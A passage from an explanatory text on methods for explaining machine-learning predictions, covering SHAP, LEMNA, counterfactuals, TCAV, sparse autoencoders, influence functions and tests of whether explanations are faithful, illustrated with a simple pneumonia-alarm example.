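A linear explanation also does not show which other inputs it applies to. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use "coverage" for how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and "precision" for how often they are then right. Their later method, presented in *Anchors*, explains a prediction with a sufficient rule, meaning that while the rule's conditions hold, changes to the other features almost never alter the prediction.

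Suppose again that the alarm sounds at a score of 1 and that all combinations are equally common. The rule "cloudiness is at least 0.5" covers our patient and half of all patients, and the alarm sounds for 75% of the patients it covers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 95% but reduces coverage to 10%. A doctor could read either rule as easily as one of MYCIN's. But the anchor only summarises the alarm's behaviour and doesn't describe how the network produces it, because the network contains no such rule.

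### Shapley values

Another way to divide the credit comes from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should share what they earn together. Let *v*(*S*) be what a subset *S* of the players would earn without the others. Player *i*'s Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of players, |*S*| is the size of the subset, and the sum runs over every subset that leaves out *i*. The factorials make this an average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. In an explanation, the players are the features and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are present.

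The alarm's two inputs can be added in only two orders. Adding cloudiness first gives 1 to cloudiness and 0 to fluid, while adding fluid first gives 0.5 to each, and both results also appeared with integrated gradients. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.75 for cloudiness and 0.25 for fluid.

Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the score with all the features and the score with none.
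- Symmetry: two features that always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods into this framework under the name SHAP. They observed that LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all of three properties. The first is that the numbers add up to the score, and the second is that missing features get nothing. The third, which they call consistency, is that a feature's share never falls when a change to the model leaves all that feature's contributions the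 same or larger. LIME with its usual weights can fail the first and third, and the prediction of 1.125 is an example of it failing the first.

### How SHAP estimates them

The formula needs a score for every subset of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. The pneumonia records of the 1990s listed 46 findings, which gives about 70 trillion subsets for each patient. At a million runs of the model per second, one explanation would take more than two years.

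Lundberg and Lee's general solution, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with different weights. A copy that keeps *s* of the *n* features gets the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when *s* is 0 or *n*, so the linear model has to match both the score with no features and the full score exactly. For the alarm, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The closest fit to the remaining scores, 1 for cloudiness alone and 0.5 for fluid alone, is then 0.75 and 0.25. These are the Shapley values, and the prediction for our patient is now exactly 1.

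With many features, the software fits this regression to a sample of subsets. In the usual procedure, as *RelShap* (2026) describes it, the software uses every subset if the user has allowed enough runs. Otherwise it draws subsets at random, choosing the size first, and the estimate contains some sampling error. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), the estimate improves substantially if the software draws each subset together with its complement, so that every feature appears equally often.

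Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. For deep networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers, as DeepLIFT does. It is faster but approximate, because it treats the input features as independent and parts of the network as linear.

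### Which question each method answers

The alarm now has several explanations for the same patient, all of them arithmetically correct:

| Method | Cloudiness | Fluid | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast would the score change if this finding changed slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | How far would the score fall if this finding alone disappeared? |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much does this finding add if both grow together from zero? |
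| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does this finding add on average, over both orders of arrival? |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | Which separate effects best match the four combinations? |

A doctor deciding whether to drain the fluid would want the second row, because it gives the effect of removing the fluid alone. The bottom two rows have the same coefficients, but the linear fit adds a constant of 0.125 that isn't attributed to either finding.

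Lundberg and Lee's result favours Shapley values, but it depends on treating each feature as either present or absent. The two MYCIN-style rules, whose combined certainty is *a* + *b* − *ab*, give the same four scores as the network for this patient, so their Shapley values are also the same. Integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25) for the rules and (2/3, 1/3) for the network, because its path from the baseline passes through partial strengths, where the two formulas differ. By Lundberg and Lee's standard this breaks consistency, since each finding's contributions are the same in both models. But Shapley values do not reflect a difference that matters to a doctor who cares what happens when a finding is half as strong.

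### Two ways to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so the software has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. One option is to compare the case with a single reference, as the Wells Fargo method for credit notices does. The other common options average over many people:

Independent removal: *v*(*S*) = average of *f* with the features in *S* fixed and the rest drawn from other people's records

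Conditional removal: *v*(*S*) = average of *f* over people who share the values in *S*

Independent and conditional removal give the same result when the features are unrelated. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have neither finding and the other half are exactly like our patient. The average score is 0.5 and our patient's is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two findings. Independent removal gives cloudiness 0.375 and fluid 0.125. Conditional removal gives each 0.25, because the findings always occur together in this clinic, so either one is enough to predict a score of 1.

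Both kinds of removal have a drawback. Independent removal runs the alarm on patients with fluid but no cloudiness, though the clinic has no such patients. With real records, it could produce a pregnant 80-year-old, and a model's output for such a patient may mean very little. Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, using records of 25,535 people. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, but conditional removal still gave it credit because it is correlated with waist size and other features the model used.

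Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, they ranked each applicant's features and set them to the average one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent removal. This result favours independent removal for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but the test's design almost guaranteed it. For a linear model, independent removal ranks features by exactly how far setting each one to the average moves the prediction.

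In their other example, the researchers wanted to learn about the world. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then trained a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. A biologist looking for candidates to test would prefer that, but a hospital checking whether a model relies on a scanner artefact would not, because the method could give some of the artefact's credit to features that are merely correlated with it.

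Recent papers still disagree. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that conditional removal should not be used with correlated features because it treats correlation as causation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and estimates the unknown averages with large models for tabular data. Lundberg and Lee contributed to the confusion by defining SHAP with conditional averages but assuming that features were independent when calculating it in practice. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "SHAP value" alone which version was used.

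### LEMNA and computer code

Related features are a particular problem in security, where a single byte of a program often means nothing without its neighbours. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that locates the start of each function in a program, one of the first steps in analysing malware. The network reads up to 200 bytes and gives each a probability of being a function start. In one example, it correctly picked the byte 83 after a run of four 90s. The code 90 is an instruction to do nothing, and compilers often insert several as padding before a function.

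LIME gives each byte its own coefficient, which assumes that bytes contribute separately, and it treats the network's decision boundary near the input as roughly linear. Guo and colleagues argue that both assumptions often fail for security models. A poor fit matters more for code than for photographs, because one wrongly highlighted byte can mislead an analyst about what the code does, whereas a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object do little harm.

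LEMNA, their alternative, begins as LIME does, by blanking out random features and recording the network's answers. It then makes two changes to the surrogate. The first is a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ in total:

Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ *S*

Statisticians call this constraint the fused lasso. When *S* is small, neighbouring bytes get nearly equal coefficients and tend to appear in the explanation together. In a product review, the same constraint would pick out "not worth the price" rather than "not" alone.

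LEMNA also replaces the single linear model with a weighted mixture of several, which together can follow a curved boundary. It fits them by alternately assigning each altered copy of the input to one of the models and refitting each model to its assigned copies. It then picks the model that fits best around the input and lists the features with the largest coefficients.

For the function-start networks, the typical error in the predicted probability was 0.15 to 0.18 with LIME and 0.01 to 0.02 with LEMNA. For a detector of malicious PDF files, it was 0.118 with LIME and 0.026 with LEMNA. These errors measure only how closely each method matched the model's score on the inputs being explained. LEMNA's mixture can match a score more easily than LIME's single line, so its lower error is weak evidence that it listed the right features. In a more direct test, the networks recognised at most about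 25% of the function starts after the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest were blanked out. Guo and colleagues also tried SHAP and found it very slow and less accurate than LIME on these tasks.

The analyst has to decide how strongly to group the features. Guo and colleagues set *S* to 0.0001 for program code and to 10,000 for the PDF detector, whose 135 features are counts and other properties with no natural order. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) rebuilt LEMNA for four security systems and also used 10,000 for the two whose inputs are not sequences. At that setting the grouping has almost no effect, so LEMNA differs from LIME mainly in its use of a mixture.

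## Counterfactuals, concepts and similar cases

Heat maps, LIME and SHAP attach numbers to pixels, words or measurements. People affected by a decision often want to know other things, such as what would have changed it, whether the model used a particular sign of disease, or which earlier patients the current patient resembles.

### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this statement without knowing anything about the model. To find it, the software keeps the model *f* fixed and searches for a changed input *x*′:

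min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises an output that differs from the desired output *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the original input *x*. The software solves for *x*′, increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

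MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies from person to person, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features.

Suppose a doctor asks what would lower our patient's score on the two-finding alarm from 1 to 0.5. The findings add up to 1.5 and would have to fall to a total of 0.5. Removing all the cloudiness would do this, leaving (0, 0.5). So would removing all the fluid and half the cloudiness, leaving (0.5, 0), or reducing both findings to 0.25. If we measure distance by adding up the changes, each divided by how much that finding varies among patients, all three are equally close to the original when both findings vary equally, and (0, 0.5) is nearest when cloudiness varies more. If we add up squared changes instead, (0.5, 0) is nearest.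 Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may depend on something they cannot change.

A poor choice of distance can produce absurd results. In one experiment, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The researchers asked what would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After the researchers adjusted for the spread of each feature, the same student would have needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, up from 18.3.

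The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students, from the same network, did not change their race. A feature's absence from a counterfactual is therefore no evidence that the model ignored it.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by changing the input as described. If the output differs from the one stated, the counterfactual is false. A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. For example, it may state that a loan applicant would be approved with a higher income if everything else stayed the same, but an applicant who changes jobs for a higher salary may lose credit for long employment.

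### Counterfactual images

The nearest counterfactual for an image is usually useless as an explanation, because changes too small for a person to see can make a network assign the image to a different class. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that the resulting images lie just outside the range of real ones. A useful counterfactual has to look like a real image, so researchers produce it with a generative model.

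In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers of skin lesions in 2023, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generators that take a photograph and a target score and return an altered photograph. Training rewarded a generator for photographs that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, that the classifier gave the target score, and that the generator could turn back into the originals. The researchers then made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant.

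For each classifier, two dermatologists compared the versions of 192 original photographs without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they noticed. Darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign, was the most common difference for all five classifiers. But the surrounding skin often differed too, in brown spots, hair or an overall pink tint. The researchers found no dermatological literature that established these as common signs of melanoma.

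DeGrave and colleagues checked the result for pinkness by changing only the colour of 20,260 photographs. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's risk estimates and raised another's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The researchers had learned little more from three kinds of saliency map than that a classifier might be using the lesion area of the image.

An image counterfactual misleads if the generator changes something that the classifier ignores. To test for this, researchers added a red dot to every melanoma photograph in a generator's training set. The classifier had never seen such dots, so it was unlikely to rely on them. An earlier version of the method altered the dot anyway, because its second network compared the altered images only with real photographs that had received the target score, and those often had dots. The researchers' version compared the altered images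 with all real photographs and left the dot unchanged.

Even a reliable image generator can leave the cause of a classifier's decision unclear. Many "malignant" versions had darker skin around the lesion, but the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Both are worrying, but a developer would need to fix them differently.

Newer audits use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes a diffusion model that adds signs of disease to a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels. Experts judged the results realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes altering images of bowel tumours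 to change a model's prediction of a DNA-repair fault. Three other classifiers changed their predictions in the same direction, which suggests that the alterations were more than adversarial noise. This is weaker evidence that the counterfactuals were faithful to the audited model, because if that model relied on a shortcut the others did not share, a faithful counterfactual would change only its prediction.

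A faithful counterfactual also describes the model rather than the disease. Adding brown spots may raise a classifier's melanoma score even if brown spots have nothing to do with melanoma. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither a more accurate model nor a more faithful explanation can solve this problem, because a model can predict an outcome without working the way the disease does. Researchers need outside evidence, such as an experiment on the disease itself.

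### Testing for a named concept

The dermatologists had to work out for themselves what had changed in each image. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) instead starts from a concept the user has already named. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with the example of whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

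The user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, and records each picture's list of unit outputs at a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the lists for the striped pictures from the others. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped side.

The method next measures how the zebra score changes in that direction. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output for a photograph *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network up to the score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

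*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

A positive *S*(*x*) means that making the layer's output slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive, so it is a global explanation of the class.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

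The medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with it, including scars from laser treatment. These scars, like chest drains, are signs of treatment, so even an accurate high score for them may not be reassuring. For grade 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and the doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight.

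Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs with printed captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

A TCAV explanation is false if the vector does not represent the concept it is named after. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example pictures showed suits. If every example of a chest drain also shows a collapsed lung, the "drain" vector will partly represent the collapsed lung.

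The score also has the weaknesses of a gradient. When the alarm is saturated, neither cloudiness nor fluid would count as a positive influence, even though the alarm uses only those two features. Because the score counts only the sign of each effect and ignores its size, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores as high as one with a large positive effect.

### Looking for concepts without labels

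TCAV can test only the concepts someone thinks of, and each concept needs its own examples. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that such examples can be hard to collect in medical imaging. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network that learns to represent a larger network's internal output as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number will stand for one concept, even though the original units mix several.

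*SCALE* (2026) applies one to a pathology model that describes each small piece of a tissue slide with 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder turns this description *x* into 12,288 numbers *z* and then tries to rebuild it:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt description, and the second penalises activity in *z*, which pushes most of its entries to zero. In *PSF-Med* (2026), an autoencoder for the medical language model MedGemma has about 16,000 features but uses only about 77 of them for each token, and it reproduces all but 0.54% of the variation.

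*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed medical results. The team trained autoencoders on two image models' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For one model, BiomedParse, ten features recovered 87.8% of the full representation's AUC at recognising anatomy. The full AUC was 0.907, so ten features reached about 0.80. The percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full AUC.

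A language model then named the 100 most coherent features of each image model from the scans that activated them most. In a separate run, the same language model picked the right name from five options for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of the other model's, against 20 expected by chance. The names covered things such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the patient's age or sex. No clinician checked them, and the scans excluded disease, so the study does not show that these autoencoders can find a concept such as pneumonia.

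Wesp and colleagues also ran the procedure on an untrained network with random weights. Some autoencoders reconstructed this network's output about as well as that of the trained models, although the untrained network's output was much less useful for recognising anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence of meaningful concepts. The concepts may also not be unique. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), on prostate cancer, cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

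An explanation of this kind can be false because the feature also responds to things its name does not cover, or because the final prediction does not depend on the feature, even if the name is perfect. Changing the feature and running the rest of the model again would test whether the prediction depends on it.

### Influential cases and similar cases

A model's behaviour also depends on the examples it learned from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would differ if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the effect. If *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, removing example *z* from *n* training examples changes the loss on a new case by about

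(1/*n*) ∇*L*(new case)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

These gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not the pixels. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and reflects how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. A positive result means the example helped, because the error would rise without it.

Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retrained the classifier, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. The formula for the estimates assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but deep networks generally do not meet these conditions. An influence score can be checked by retraining without the example and comparing the actual effect with the predicted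 one, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

Retrieving similar cases is simpler. The software describes each image with a list of numbers, usually from a network's later layers, and shows the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's. A doctor can compare these cases directly with the patient's. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report benefits from example-based explanations in several studies. However, a doctor could easily assume that the model learned its answer from the cases shown.

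Training cases that resemble a new case may have had almost no effect on the model's prediction for it. If a training X-ray is identical to the new one but the model already fits it perfectly, its gradient is zero and so is its influence. If there are a thousand similar X-rays, removing one changes little because the model can learn the same thing from the others. An unusual or wrongly labelled X-ray can matter much more. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their classifier less likely to recognise another 7, because the two images were very different as inputs to the model. A developer looking for wrong labels therefore needs influence scores, while a doctor who wants to know how comparable patients fared needs similar cases.

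How similar two cases are also depends on who or what compares them. *Explainable Image Similarity* describes a benign and a malignant skin lesion that look alike to a non-expert, but a network trained to compare images rated them only 21.9% similar. Similar cases found by a different network from the one that made the diagnosis may be medically useful, but they do not explain the diagnosis. Even cases found by the same network show only which patients it represents in a similar way, not which features led to its answer. Prototype networks avoid part of this problem because they compare the input with stored examples as a step in making the prediction.

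## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A radiologist can sometimes check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but there is no comparable record of which pixels a deep network used. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the network or its input in a known way and checking whether the explanation fits the result.

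Faithfulness tests are common in research. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers, of which 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Everyday practice seems less rigorous. The same team questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly measures plausibility, and about 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

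### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and redrew the saliency map. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network had learned.

Their main example was a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomised it in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. Their measures of similarity included whether the two maps ranked the pixels in the same order and had the same visual structure.

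Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the ReLU units, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses guided backpropagation to add fine detail to Grad-CAM, also failed.

Integrated gradients was harder to classify because, in one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline survived because the method multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are random. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also attributed the similarity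 between maps before and after randomisation to this multiplication, and found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Yet its guided backpropagation maps marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and the researchers thought that an analyst could mistake its integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones.

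They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that traces the ribs and the heart on an X-ray could therefore look sensible without reflecting anything the network had learned about disease.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Some of these failures may have come from the choice of images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a typical test image has one object in the middle. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps could be similar and both be right.

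Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network and the random one should respond to different things. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt the test is demanding enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

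In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the order of randomisation. Randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in an image, for example, no later layer can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a network with these connections, its scores still correlated with the original ones.

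A correct explanation can fail this test, as the two-finding alarm shows. The alarm's output layer multiplies the hidden unit's value by −1 and adds 1. For our patient, the hidden unit outputs 0, so if we replace the −1 with any random number, the product is still 0, the score is still 1 and the gradient is still (0, 0). The gradient fails the test because it did not change, although it was correct both times.

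Noise creates the opposite problem, because two maps of unrelated random dots have almost no similarity, and a method that produced only such maps would score very highly. Binder and colleagues argue that this helps explain why noisy gradient maps do well. They also ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that weight randomisation can show whether an explanation depends on the network at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

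*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs, neither of which starts at the output. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes much of the advantage of noise. The largest gap in similarity between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore explained some of the difference between methods, but apparently not most of it.

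Their other repair compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. A faithful map's entropy should rise once the whole network is random. No method was consistently the best across the four combinations of network and images they tried.

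Researchers still use the original test, but the result can depend on how they measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps look almost unchanged after randomisation on two measures, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00, but score only 0.45 to 0.56 on the structural similarity index. *Playing the network backward* leaves that index out of its own test because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. Sarpong and Commey regard the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

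### Deleting the evidence

Deletion tests leave the network alone and change the input. The software ranks the regions of an image by their attributions, removes them one after another from the top of the list, and records how the score *s* falls. If it falls steeply, the map probably found regions the network relied on. In a common version, which Shanklin and colleagues describe, the software replaces squares of nine by nine pixels with random values and averages the fall over *L* steps:

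average fall = (1/(*L* + 1)) Σ [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with the top *k* squares replaced)], for *k* = 0 to *L*

An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the model's score should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

For text, researchers often use a pair of measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. If *R* is the set of words the explanation selects, then

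sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the words in *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the words in *R*)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, because the selected words alone keep the score high, and a high comprehensiveness value, because the score drops sharply without them. The two measures can conflict when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a patient has both of the alarm's findings at full strength, and an explanation selects only cloudiness. Cloudiness alone keeps the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Removing cloudiness also leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value. Both results are correct, because cloudiness is enough to set off the alarm but is not necessary.

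These measures also depend on how widely the network's evidence is spread across the input. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The model classified cases as well as before, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. SHAP may have become less accurate, or the new model may have drawn on more words, so that no short list could have been sufficient. Either way, a developer who retrains a model cannot assume that earlier test results for its explanations still hold.

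The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered inputs, such as an X-ray with squares of random dots on it, resemble nothing in the training data. If the score falls, the deletion may have removed evidence the network used, or the network may be responding unpredictably to a strange picture. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because these keep the colours of the original and look less out of place. They acknowledge that the images are still partly implausible and that a different replacement would give different measurements.

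### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) answered this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and trains a new network on what is left, so the network is trained on images with such gaps. If it is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

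Many popular methods did no better in the ROAR test than deleting pixels at random. Only certain methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did better. Later researchers used ROAR to test their own methods. For example, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps passed both ROAR and weight randomisation.

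Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. In the earlier clinic example, half the patients have neither finding and the rest have both, like our patient. The alarm uses cloudiness, but a network retrained without it could separate the two groups perfectly by the fluid alone, so ROAR would show no loss of accuracy.

The same thing could happen with a shortcut. If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, and researchers delete the drains from the images and retrain, the new network may learn to recognise the collapsed lung itself. Its accuracy would show that the drains were replaceable, which is useful to know when designing a new model, but it would not show whether the original network had relied on them.

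### Why the tests conflict

For our usual patient, four explanation methods gave four different attributions, and the winner depends on the test. One can read an attribution as a prediction: removing a finding should lower the score by that finding's attribution, and removing a tenth of it should lower the score by a tenth as much. The error is then the average of (predicted fall − actual fall)². With one finding changed at a time in the first two tests, and both removed together in the last, the errors are:

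| Attribution (cloudiness, fluid) | Reduce a finding by a tenth | Remove a finding | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Occlusion (0.5, 0) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients (2/3, 1/3) | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0 |

The attribution (0, 0) has no error for small changes, because the findings add up to 1.5 and a slight reduction leaves the score at 1. But removing the cloudiness halves the score, which (0, 0) does not show. Occlusion has no error when one finding is removed, but only because the test repeats the measurement that produced the attribution. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have no error when both findings are removed, because their attributions add up to the whole score.

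Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts are not limited to saturated models. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019 and that generalises the error in the table. For an attribution *φ* and random changes *I* to the input,

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and for this example the changes *I* are these four removals. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation selects its two highest-ranked features. The three explanations below then get these results:

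| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature is the worst on the other two measures. The two features it selects produce a score of only 1 without the others, because most of this model's score comes from combinations of features.

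The proof shows that reversals can happen, so even careful measurement cannot guarantee that all reasonable tests will agree. It does not show how often reversals happen.

### Choosing a test

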